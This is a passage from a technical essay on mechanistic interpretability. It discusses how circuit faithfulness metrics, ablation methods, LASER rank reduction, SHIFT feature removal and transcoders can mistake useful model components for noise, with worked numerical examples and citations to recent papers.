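The negative heads work against the right answer in this task, much as leftover memorisation did in the modular-addition network, so leaving them out could easily be defended as denoising. Wang and colleagues guessed instead that the heads help the model hedge, because cross-entropy loss heavily penalises confident mistakes.

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) examined what head 10.7 does across ordinary web text. Their opening example is "All's fair in love and". Earlier parts of the model predict "love" again because the word has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more likely. It also suppresses a third "Adobe" in a sentence about Adobe users who picked easy-to-guess Adobe passwords.

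McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the head's effect copy suppression explains by removing everything else the head does. They compared the resulting change in the model's predictions with the change from fully ablating the head's direct effect on the output. The first change, measured by KL divergence, was 23.1% as large as the second, so they count 76.9% of the head's effect as explained. Because they used KL divergence and not the loss, a stripped-down head would not score higher for making the model better at predicting text.

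Removing the head raises the model's average loss on web text and turns the model from slightly overconfident to underconfident. McDougall and colleagues don't know why such heads form, and they note that the effect on confidence may be a by-product of suppressing naive copying. But the head is not noise, because it lowers the loss on the kind of text the model learned from. Training therefore favoured keeping it, whereas weight decay gradually removed the memorised material from the modular-addition network.

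A negative head, which discourages copying, looks harmful in the indirect object task because researchers chose sentences in which the right answer is always a name that has already appeared. Discouraging copying will therefore almost always lower the score. A circuit without the negative heads may still be a good account of how the model finds the right name, but it describes the model's confidence poorly.

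The negative heads also complicate ablation. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers, later heads made up for some of the loss. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of this compensation, because they had less to suppress and so subtracted less. How much they subtract therefore depends on which other heads are working.

### Completeness

The simpler circuit scored well despite its missing heads, so Wang and colleagues needed a second test, which they call *completeness*. Suppose a model has two circuits for a task, and either is enough to produce the right answer. One circuit alone would get a perfect score but be only half of the explanation. Researchers can detect the omission by ablating that circuit in the full model and seeing that the model still works.

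In general, they remove a set of heads $K$ from both the circuit $C$ and the full model $M$, and compare the average logit differences $F$:

$$\left|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\right|.$$

In a complete circuit, this gap is small for every possible $K$. There are too many sets to test them all, so Wang and colleagues tried random sets, whole classes of heads, and sets they built one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible. The published circuit did well on the first two kinds of set, and the simpler circuit did clearly worse. On the third kind, both circuits failed badly, and the gap for the published circuit reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference.

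Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, use a weaker definition of completeness, which requires the model to fail at the task once the circuit is removed. This test can detect backup heads missing from the circuit, because the remaining model could use them to succeed, but not missing negative heads, which only make the remaining model more likely to fail.

Whether a search finds negative heads depends partly on how it ranks the parts of the model. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) rank connections between parts by the size of their estimated effect, ignoring its sign. They note that choosing the connections with the most positive effects would give a better-performing circuit but discard important negative connections. On a task that asks for a category, such as "gems" after "diamonds, and other", one method found a circuit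 that fully matched the model's score, while circuits based on exact measurements did not. They warn that the method may have done so by missing heads that lower the score.

The algorithm that Hsu and colleagues propose carries a similar risk. They say that an ideal circuit should replicate the model rather than get the best score, and their method is good at ranking negative heads as important. But the pruning step in their pseudocode drops any head whose removal raises the circuit's score, and that is how a negative head would behave. (Their text describes a safer rule, which removes the heads with the smallest effect.)

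### Agreement with the model or success at the task

One way to avoid rewarding overconfidence is to score a circuit by how closely it matches the model's predictions. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, built a search algorithm called ACDC that scores circuits this way. It starts with the whole model and works backwards from the output. At each connection, it replaces the signal with the one from a corrupted prompt, such as a sentence with different names. If this increases the KL divergence from the full model's predictions by less than a set threshold, the algorithm permanently deletes the connection.

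When Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference, the search never recovered the negative heads, because deleting those heads improves the score. When they used KL divergence, which measures agreement with the original network, the search recovered them only when the threshold was very small. An agreement measure therefore makes it possible to find negative heads but doesn't guarantee it.

Yu and colleagues use accuracy to measure whether a circuit can do the task on its own. They reject KL divergence over the whole vocabulary because, they argue, a circuit is supposed to explain one ability and shouldn't be penalised for differing from the model on unrelated words. They also reject the average logit difference, because a few extreme prompts can dominate it and because people use a model's probabilities, not its raw logits.

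Their objection to KL divergence has some merit. GPT-2 small gives the right name a probability of only 49%, so much of a full comparison would concern words other than the two names. But accuracy is too coarse to replace it. McDougall and colleagues note that the negative heads don't suppress the right name enough to change the model's top prediction. A circuit could therefore leave them out without losing accuracy.

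Yu and colleagues' method is closer to an agreement measure than their argument suggests. They train each circuit to give the full model's top answer, right or wrong, and use accuracy only to evaluate the result. For the indirect object task, a reasonable compromise would be to compare the relative probabilities that the circuit and the full model assign to the two names on each prompt. This would ignore unrelated words but still detect a circuit that is too confident.

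### CPR and CMD

Mueller and colleagues argue that researchers have been using the word "faithfulness" for two different aims. One is to find the parts that help a model do a task. The other is to find every part that affects the task, including those that do harm. Their benchmark gives each aim its own score. For a given search method, they build circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and plot the faithfulness ratio against size. If $C_k$ is the circuit with a share $k$ of the connections, the two scores are

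$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right|dk.$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and a ratio of 1, so the best possible score is 0. If one method's circuits have a ratio of 1.2 at every size and another's have a ratio of 0.8, their CPRs are 1.2 and 0.8, but both have a CMD of 0.2. A method whose circuits always matched the model's performance would have the best possible CMD, 0, but its CPR of 1 would be lower than the first method's 1.2.

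The definitions also imply that

$$\text{CMD} = 1 - \text{CPR} + 2A,$$

where $A$ is the area between the curve and 1 wherever the curve is above 1. If no circuit ever scores above 100%, $A$ is zero and the two measures rank methods in exactly the same order. They can disagree only about circuits that outperform the model.

The search methods differ mainly in how they decide which connections matter. *Activation patching* swaps in the signal from another prompt at one connection at a time and measures the effect. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) estimates these effects from gradients, which is much faster. A more careful version, EAP-IG, averages gradients over several steps between the original and the altered prompt, and can take the steps in the model's inputs or in its activations. *Uniform gradient sampling* (UGS) learns which connections to keep by trying to preserve the model's predictions.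 These are some of the CMD scores for GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5, a model with 0.5 billion parameters:

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Activation patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
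| UGS | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

Across all the tasks and models, EAP-IG on inputs generally does best on both CMD and CPR. EAP-IG on activations and UGS come close on CMD but do less well on CPR. Mueller and colleagues find the lower CPR of UGS unsurprising, because a method trained to preserve the model's behaviour would not favour helpful parts over harmful ones.

Activation patching does badly on Qwen-2.5 even though it measures each effect exactly. Part of the reason may be that Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer examples because it is slow. They also point out that the effect of ablating connections one at a time may not predict the effect of ablating many together. For example, the negative heads subtract less when the name movers are gone.

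### Averages that hide disagreement

A ratio of exactly 1 can also be misleading. Suppose the model has logit differences of 1 and 5 on two prompts and the circuit has 5 and 1, with a baseline of zero. Both average 3, so the ratio is 1, even though the circuit reverses the model's pattern across the two prompts. CMD has the same problem if it is computed from averages.

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a stricter measure, *hard faithfulness*, which checks for each prompt whether the circuit and the model predict the same word. This detects circuits that give different answers, but it would miss the disagreement in the example, because all four logit differences favour the right answer. KL divergence would detect it. If one counts only the two candidate answers, the model gives the right one probabilities of 73% and 99.3% on the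 two prompts, while the circuit gives it 99.3% and 73%. The average KL divergence is about 0.52, whereas a perfect copy would score 0.

Positive and negative effects can also cancel during the search for a circuit, because the same connection may help at one word of a sentence and hurt at another. Haklay and colleagues ranked the connections in GPT-2 small for the indirect object task twice, once by adding up the sizes of these effects and once by letting opposite signs cancel. The two lists of the top 1% of connections differed by 17.1%, whereas lists made with the same method from different subsets of the data differed by only 3.9%.

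Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the published indirect object circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. On a few prompts its score reaches tens of thousands of per cent, presumably because the model's own logit difference there is close to zero. The score also depends on the order of the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences before dividing, and Miller and colleagues got much higher scores when they divided first. In the two-prompt example, dividing first gives ratios of 500 per cent and 20 per cent, which average 260 per cent.

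### How the ablation changes the score

Miller and colleagues then kept the circuit fixed and changed how they ablated the rest of the model. The original score of 87% came from ablating whole heads. But Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections between heads at particular words, so Miller and colleagues ablated every connection outside the circuit. The median score rose to well over 100%. They find this worrying because this version of the test best represents what Wang and colleagues claimed.

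This circuit scores above 100% even though it includes the negative heads, so such a score doesn't prove that a circuit has left them out. The negative heads may still help explain the high score. In this task they respond to the name movers, so a test that cut the connections between the two groups would weaken the suppression and raise the score. Miller and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

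Replacing signals with those from a single other sentence instead of an average also lowered the score, as did ignoring the circuit's restriction to particular words. The score was higher for sentences that name the subject first, and it rose steadily with the number of sentences used to compute the average.

They argue that there is often no single correct way to ablate, because the choice of ablation helps define the task. Their clearest example is a tiny transformer that researchers compiled from a known program instead of training it. The program calculates the share of characters so far that are x's. One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Replacing its signal with the signal from another input therefore changes nothing, and the connection doesn't count as part of the circuit. If the signal is replaced with zero, the position information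 is lost, so the connection does count as part of the circuit under that test.

Yu and colleagues' strictest claim is that well-known circuits perform at close to random levels when everything outside the circuit is set to zero. They consider other kinds of ablation too lenient because the replaced signals still contain traces of the original information. But Wang and colleagues replaced signals with averages chosen to preserve some information, including the fact that a name comes next. Their circuit was meant to explain how the model chooses between two names. Setting everything else to zero also tests whether the circuit can work out that a name is needed, so failing that test is weak evidence against the narrower claim.

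### Keeping components or keeping connections

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) examines which connections researchers keep when they test a circuit, a choice they often make without comment. A search may select particular connections, but many tests keep every outgoing connection from any component with at least one selected connection. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this *source-level* evaluation. *Edge-level* evaluation keeps only the selected connections.

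Researchers used ACDC to find 75 circuits in five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, for example by giving D after "A B C D ... A B C". The circuits looked up to 85 percentage points more accurate under source-level evaluation than under edge-level evaluation. Many of the circuits that looked accurate therefore relied on connections that weren't in them.

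For the indirect object circuit, Miller and colleagues found the opposite: the score was higher when they kept only the listed connections. The two results are compatible because they come from different tasks, and one is for accuracy while the other is for the logit difference. Extra connections raise the score if they help with the task and lower it if they carry suppression, so no standard correction converts one kind of score into the other.

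Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that very different circuits can perform equally well. They varied how common the words in the sequences were, and ACDC selected different connections for common and rare words. Yet circuits found with one group of words worked about as well on the others. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches with the same group of words gave different circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two separate rules. In those models, the circuits differed in what they computed as well as in their connections.

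Their results also complicate the benchmark rankings. At the same sizes as the ACDC circuits, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the accuracy of the three largest models, while the ACDC circuits recovered 79% to 99%. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that EAP-IG scores each connection separately, so the selected connections may not form a working path. The ACDC circuits in these models keep roughly 3% to 9% of the connections. Mueller and colleagues define CPR and CMD over a range of circuit sizes, and circuits with less than a tenth of the connections cover only a tenth of that range. A method can therefore rank first on both scores and still do poorly on circuits small enough for a person to read.

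## Language models that improve when parts are removed

A circuit test keeps only a small part of a language model. Researchers have also tried removing only a small part, and some models scored higher afterwards. In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) simplified a single weight matrix in each model they studied, with no further training, using a method they call layer-selective rank reduction (LASER). One model's accuracy nearly doubled on one set of factual questions.

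### How to simplify a weight matrix

A weight matrix turns one list of activations into another. Any matrix $W$ can be written as a sum of simple components:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Each component detects one pattern $v_i$ in the input and adds one pattern $u_i$ to the output. The *singular value* $\sigma_i$ gives its strength. A *low-rank approximation* keeps the strongest components and drops the others, and its *rank* is the number it keeps. Here is a small case:

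$$\begin{pmatrix}5&3\\3&5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&4\\4&4\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two components have singular values of 8 and 2, so the rank-1 approximation is the matrix whose entries are all 4. For the input (1, 1), the full matrix and the approximation both give (8, 8). For (1, 0) and (0, 1), the full matrix gives (5, 3) and (3, 5), while the approximation gives (4, 4) for both because only the weak component distinguished them. Dropping that component removes noise if the difference between 5 and 3 arose by chance, but otherwise it removes something the network learned. The size of the singular value doesn't show which is the case, and the same is true of the weak components that self-distillation shrinks.

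### Where the reductions helped

Sharma and colleagues first tested LASER on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, using CounterFact, a set of prompts about facts such as a person's mother tongue. Simplifying the attention matrices made little difference. Simplifying the feed-forward matrices, which belong to the layers' neurons, hurt performance in early layers but improved it from about layer 20 onwards. The best result came from keeping only 1% of the components of one matrix in the last layer.

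They then searched for the best reduction for each of three models on each of eight tasks. These are the accuracies on the four tasks that depend most on factual knowledge:

| Task | RoBERTa | GPT-J | Llama 2 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 17.3% → 19.3% | 13.1% → 24.0% | 35.6% → 37.6% |
| Wikidata questions | 28.0% → 30.7% | 51.8% → 65.9% | 59.5% → 62.0% |
| FEVER (is a claim true?) | 50.0% → 52.3% | 50.2% → 56.2% | 59.3% → 64.5% |
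| HotPotQA (multi-step questions) | 6.1% → 6.7% | 19.6% → 19.5% | 16.5% → 17.2% |

The original GPT-J had mostly answered with common words such as "the" or "of" on the CounterFact prompts that it got right only after the reduction. When Sharma and colleagues ran the model with only the weak components of the matrix, it gave either common words or wrong answers of the right type, such as the wrong language. They suggest that the full matrix holds conflicting answers, which combine to produce a common word. The gains were largest for facts that appear rarely in the training text. Sharma and colleagues describe LASER as a kind of denoising that makes weakly learned facts accessible.

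### Did the model know the answer?

Part of this reading is well supported. LASER adds nothing to the model except the choice of which matrix to reduce and by how much. Even a choice among 4,000 reductions carries only about 12 bits of information, too few to supply the roughly 5,700 correct answers that GPT-J gained on the CounterFact test prompts. The information behind those answers must already have been in the network.

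It is much less clear that *noise* was hiding it. Sharma and colleagues chose each reduction using the correct answers to a fifth of the task's examples, then tested it on the rest. This guards against a lucky choice, but it also means that they found seven different versions of GPT-J across the eight tasks rather than one cleaner version. The best reduction was in layer 27 for CounterFact (counting from 0), layer 24 for FEVER and layer 14 for guessing a person's gender from a biography. For TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it was in layer 7 and kept 80% of the components. If the weak components of the last layer were simply noise, removing them should help, or at least do no harm, on nearly every task.

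The common words may not be noise either. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, gave Pythia-1B the prompt "Madrid is located in". The original model gave "the" a probability of 49.9% and "Spain" 7.9%. After LASER, the figures were 2.7% and 30.0%. But "the" is a valid next word, and the original model continued with "the north of Spain", which names the right country, although Madrid is in the centre. When the prompt ended with "in the country of", the model predicted "Spain" without LASER.

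On CounterFact, Sharma and colleagues let GPT-J produce only one token (a word or part of a word), so an answer that began with "the" was wrong whatever would have followed. Llama 2, which could produce up to ten tokens, gained only two percentage points. The one-token limit can't explain all of the improvement, since GPT-J gained 14 points on the Wikidata questions with up to ten tokens. But some of the improvement on CounterFact probably comes from a change in how the model phrases its answers.

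Chen and colleagues also reproduced the effect in a small two-layer transformer. In its training sequences, a trigger symbol was followed half the time by a target that the model could infer from earlier in the sequence, and half the time by a fixed generic symbol. The trained model gave the generic symbol a probability of about 50%, which matches the training data. Removing the second feed-forward layer raised the target's probability to about 98%. Chen and colleagues call the generic symbol noise and test on data without it, where the model without the layer is better. On the training data that model would be much worse, because always giving the target 98% would produce a loss of about 2 after a trigger, where the best possible loss is 0.69.

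Ordinary text resembles those training sequences more than it resembles a quiz. After LASER removed components from GPT-J, the model's perplexity on text like its training data rose from 4.8 to 5.0. Like the negative heads, the removed components lower the score on selected questions but help the model predict the kind of text it was trained on.

The effect also depends on the prompt. Chen and colleagues tested three newer models on school mathematics problems, with between one and eight worked examples in the prompt. These are the results for two of them:

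| Worked examples in the prompt | Phi-3 | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.0% → 66.1% | 44.7% → 46.1% |
| 2 | 72.2% → 74.4% | 50.0% → 50.7% |
| 4 | 78.2% → 77.0% | 57.6% → 55.9% |
| 8 | 82.7% → 82.3% | 56.0% → 53.8% |

The reduction helps when the prompt gives little guidance and hurts when it gives more. This makes sense if LASER partly does the job of a better prompt, but would be odd if it removed an obstacle to reasoning. *Compress to Impress* (Sreeram, Maalouf, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this view. It reports that 100 examples are usually enough to choose a good reduction, and explains that the model mainly has to adapt to the prompt format, which varies little between examples. It still describes what the reduction removes as noise from overfitting.

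### Gains on two-choice questions

When a task has only two possible answers, the argument about bits no longer shows that the model contained any knowledge of the task, because a single bit is enough to specify which answer to favour.

One of the eight tasks asks whether one sentence follows from another. GPT-J and RoBERTa, two very different models, both scored 37.1% on it. Sreeram and colleagues raised GPT-J's score to 62.9% with a variant of LASER that divides a matrix into blocks, and they present this as evidence for their method. But GPT-J's two scores add up to 100%, so the original model most likely always gave one answer and the reduced model always gave the other. If so, the 26-point gain involved no hidden knowledge.

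On the gender task, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 70.9% to 97.5%, but its loss also rose, from 3.86 to 4.20. Accuracy here depends only on whether "male" or "female" is more probable, while loss depends on the probability of the correct word among all possible words. The rise in loss corresponds to a fall in the correct word's typical probability from about 2.1% to 1.5%, even though the reduced model was far better at choosing between the two words.

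### What weak components do

In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) looked for signs of learning among the weak components. If a matrix contains only random numbers, its singular values should fall within a known range. In some of Pythia's feed-forward matrices, the smallest values fell below that range, and the corresponding patterns resembled patterns in the model's activations. Removing the weakest tenth of the components from every matrix of such a type raised perplexity more than removing a tenth from the middle.

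Fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task, made the weak components more important. Staats and colleagues found that removing them from BERT, an older language model, hardly changed accuracy if they fine-tuned the model afterwards, but sharply reduced it if they had fine-tuned the model first. They think this explains why LASER worked, since Sharma and colleagues used models that had not been fine-tuned.

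Even truly random components can matter. Staats and colleagues trained an image classifier with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values, and it reached 46% accuracy. Removing most of the singular values in those layers reduced its accuracy to chance, because the later layers had learned to rely on the details of the frozen ones. The same removal lowered an ordinary network's accuracy only from 53.5% to 50%.

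In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) divided weight matrices differently, ranking components by how sharply the average loss rises when they change. Removing the lowest-ranked components made a language model much less likely to recite passages from its training data. It also consistently damaged arithmetic and the recall of facts, but logical reasoning survived and sometimes improved. A researcher who tested only logic could easily have concluded that the removed components were noise.

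Gains like LASER's also tend to disappear when researchers reduce the whole model. *Low-Rank Compression of Language Models via Differentiable Rank Selection* (2025) reports that Llama 2's score on a set of factual questions fell from 26.0 to 22.1 after a carefully chosen reduction that left 90% of the parameters, and to 3.4 when every matrix was reduced at the same rate. *Low-Rank Tensor Approximation of Weights in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends reducing the middle layers most and sparing the early and late ones, although LASER's largest gains came from reducing late layers.

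### How to tell whether a removed part was noise

A better average score can't show that a removed part was noise, because large gains on some inputs can outweigh losses on others. A more direct test compares the model's outputs before and after the removal on many classes of input, including ones unrelated to the task. If the part was noise, the changes should be small and have no consistent direction in any class. The parts that LASER removes fail this test, because removing them consistently makes common words less likely.

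It would also help to choose the part without using the task's answers, and to try replacing it with random values of the same size as well as deleting it. If the part was noise, the random replacement should do about as well as the original, but if it does clearly worse, the part's particular values contributed to the model's performance.

### Removing gender from a classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) removed parts of a model in *Sparse Feature Circuits* because they had found out what the parts did and didn't want the model to use them. They trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by recognising either profession or gender.

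To find out which it had learned, Marks and colleagues used *sparse autoencoders*, networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few *features*, many of which people can interpret. They estimated each feature's effect on the classifier's answers, selected the 67 with the largest effects, and read passages that strongly activated each one. A few features responded to words about nursing or academic work, but many detected gendered pronouns or names. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession and set them to zero, a method they call SHIFT. As an optional last step, they retrained the final classifier on the same biased data.

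The classifiers' test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. "Gender accuracy" is how often a classifier's answer matches the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female, so 50% is ideal. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Male professors and female nurses | Female professors and male nurses |
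|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.1% | 91.1% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

Without the removed features, the classifier did much better on people who didn't fit the pattern in the training data and somewhat worse on people who did, so the features were clearly not noise. This is what the explanation predicts, so it is good evidence that the original classifier relied on gender.

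The result is weaker evidence that the explanation was needed. The post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports that removing only ten features, all from the point where words enter the model, gives 85.6%. Deleting gendered words from the biographies and training a new classifier on the same biased data gives 93.7%, or 86.5% using the layer that Marks and colleagues used. But deleting the words requires knowing already that gender is the problem, and SHIFT is meant to work without that knowledge.

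### The explanation and the improved model

In SHIFT, the explanation is the list of features and their effects, and it describes the biased classifier. Marks and colleagues used that explanation to build the improved classifier, which would be a poor guide to the original. The two classifiers differ in accuracy by 60 percentage points on female professors and male nurses, so by the agreement bound they give the same answer for at most 40% of these people.

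An explanation of the original GPT-J would have to include what LASER removes. For the Madrid prompt, it would describe the parts of the model that favour "Spain", the late feed-forward components that favour "the", and the balance between them. It could then predict both the original's answer and the effect of the reduction, whereas the reduced model would give the wrong prediction for the original's next word. It is easy to mistake the reduced model for the real GPT-J with the noise taken out, because the search for a better score came first and the explanation came afterwards.

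## Transcoders that match outputs by a different route

LASER changes a layer by deleting some of its components. Researchers can also replace a layer with a new one trained to be easier to interpret. They can make the new layer's outputs match the original's exactly on a given prompt, but that match doesn't establish how the original works.

The neurons in a language model's feed-forward layers are hard to read, partly because of *superposition*. A network often has more features to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each feature over several neurons, and each neuron takes part in many unrelated features. A *transcoder* is a substitute layer with many more neurons, only a few of which are active at once. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders for language models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters.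 If $x$ is the input to the original layer, the transcoder computes

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where each number in $z$ is the activation of one feature. Training minimises

$$\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|.$$

The first term measures how far the transcoder's output is from the original layer's. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most activations to zero, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

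Many of the features are readable. One in GPT-2 small responded most strongly to word endings such as "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", so it probably detects Polish surnames. Dunefsky and colleagues looked at 50 random features from a larger model without knowing which method had produced them, and found a clear pattern in 41. Transcoders also make it easy to trace how features affect one another. An earlier feature's direct effect on a later one is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a fixed number calculated from the weights.

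Dunefsky and colleagues measured what they call faithfulness by putting the transcoder into the model and recording how much the loss on ordinary text changed. This measures task performance, not fidelity, so a transcoder that improved the model would score better than a perfect copy.

### Replacement models

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a *cross-layer transcoder* in *Circuit Tracing*. Each of its features reads the model's activations at one layer and can write to the output of that layer and every later one. They replaced all the feed-forward layers of an 18-layer model with this transcoder and left the attention heads in place. The resulting *replacement model* runs from input to output by itself.

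Their largest replacement model gave the same top prediction as the original on 50% of test prompts. To leave out easy cases, they used only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence. Every match was therefore also a correct answer, and the replacement could not have outperformed the original on this test.

Small errors add up when the replacement model runs, because each transcoder learned from the original's activations but now receives activations that earlier transcoders have distorted. Barez and colleagues caution that the 50% comes from a fairly small model and short passages that resemble the training data. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a much higher figure, 98.7%, for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, though its prompts were chosen to study memory and not for being uncertain.

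To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues remove the mismatch. They record how much each word draws on earlier words in the original's attention heads and how the original rescales its activations, then hold both fixed. They also add an error term to each layer's output to make up for whatever the transcoder misses (see the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026). If the original layer outputs 5 and the transcoder 4.6, the error term is 0.4. The resulting *local replacement model* matches every activation and output of the original on that prompt.

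This match is no evidence about the method, because a useless transcoder that always output 0 would get an error term of 5 and match just as well. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that an exact match doesn't guarantee the same mechanisms, and Šekrst and Geld object more generally that matching outputs only tests behaviour.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed a feature's activation in the local replacement model, made the corresponding change in the original, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the discrepancies grew from layer to layer. The researchers also used the replacement model to predict how strongly each feature affects others, and these predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of ablating features.

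Replacement models whose transcoders had more features matched the original model's top prediction more often, but there were signs that they responded to changes slightly less like the original did. A researcher who chose a transcoder by its output match alone could therefore end up with a somewhat worse account of the mechanism.

### A memorised point

Olah built a toy case in which the right mechanism is known. The original layer takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each one, using two neurons per number:

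$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

Most of the numbers in a typical input are zero, and the rest are random values between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such inputs recovers almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, appear 5% of the time. The transcoder now learned an additional feature of the form

$$y \mathrel{+}= p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p\cdot x - b),$$

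where $\lambda$ is now a weight. With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, for example, the input $p$ gives $p \cdot x = 3$, so the feature has an activation of 1 and outputs $p$, which is the right answer. It stays off unless the first three numbers add up to more than 2, which is rare for other inputs. The transcoder's features for the first three numbers also shifted, so that they stayed off when the input was $p$.

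The original has no such feature, and it treats $p$ like any other input. The transcoder has memorised something that the original never did.

Sparsity rewards this because the original's method needs three active neurons for $p$, while the memorised feature does the job alone. That saves two active features 5% of the time, or 0.1 per input on average. The saving in the penalty is proportional both to how often $p$ appears and to the strength of the penalty. This fits Olah's finding that the product of the two determines whether such features form. (If the original really had memorised $p$, the same feature would be part of a correct account.)

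### Matching the response to small changes

Both layers return (1, 1, 1) for the first three numbers of $p$. But suppose the first number rises from 1 to 1.1. The original returns (1.1, 1, 1), while the memorised feature returns (1.1, 1.1, 1.1), because it responds only to the total. The *Jacobian* collects all such responses in a table, with one row for each output and one column for each input. For the first three numbers at $p$, the two tables are

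$$J_{\text{original}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

*Jacobian matching* adds a penalty for the sum of the squared differences between the tables, which is 6 here. Computing the full tables would take a lot of compute in a large model, so Olah compares how the two layers respond to small random changes, which gives the same penalty on average. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorised feature, but the features for the first three numbers remained slightly wrong.

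A transcoder could still match the original's Jacobian without using its method, by relying on features with large weights and very negative biases. Such a feature can be barely active, so it adds little to an ordinary sparsity penalty, while responding strongly to small changes in the input. Olah finds that a penalty closer to counting the active features helps a good deal.

Even so, Olah would not want a transcoder to match the Jacobian of a real network exactly, because of superposition. Suppose one feature is active and spread over ten neurons. Those neurons also help to represent other features, so the layer responds a little to changes unrelated to the active one. Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large singular value for the active feature and nine small ones, and considers the small ones an artefact that a transcoder needn't copy.

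This is another judgement about what counts as noise, made before anyone has measured what the small responses do. The original does respond in those nine directions, and the weak components of language models' weight matrices have sometimes turned out to matter. Olah may well be right that most of the small responses are noise, but showing it would require removing them from a real model and checking that its later layers behave the same. Olah calls the note preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in all its claims.

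### Two steps rewritten as one

Olah also sees a reason for optimism, because an ordinary transcoder replaces one layer at a time and has to match the original's activations after each layer. This limits how much its method can differ from the original's. Two sorting programs that had to agree on the contents of memory after every operation would probably have to be the same program.

A cross-layer transcoder can escape this limit. It has to reproduce the output of every layer, but it can produce a later layer's output without reading the earlier one's. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, demonstrates this with a small network built by hand. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true when a differs from b and c differs from d. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

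$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

The second layer has one:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

If a = 1, b = −1, c = −1 and d = 1, then $e$ and $h$ are both ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1, while $f$ and $g$ are both ReLU(−3) = 0. The second layer gives $i$ = ReLU(2 − 1) = 1, so the expression is true. If c were 1 instead, $h$ would be 0 and $i$ would be ReLU(1 − 1) = 0.

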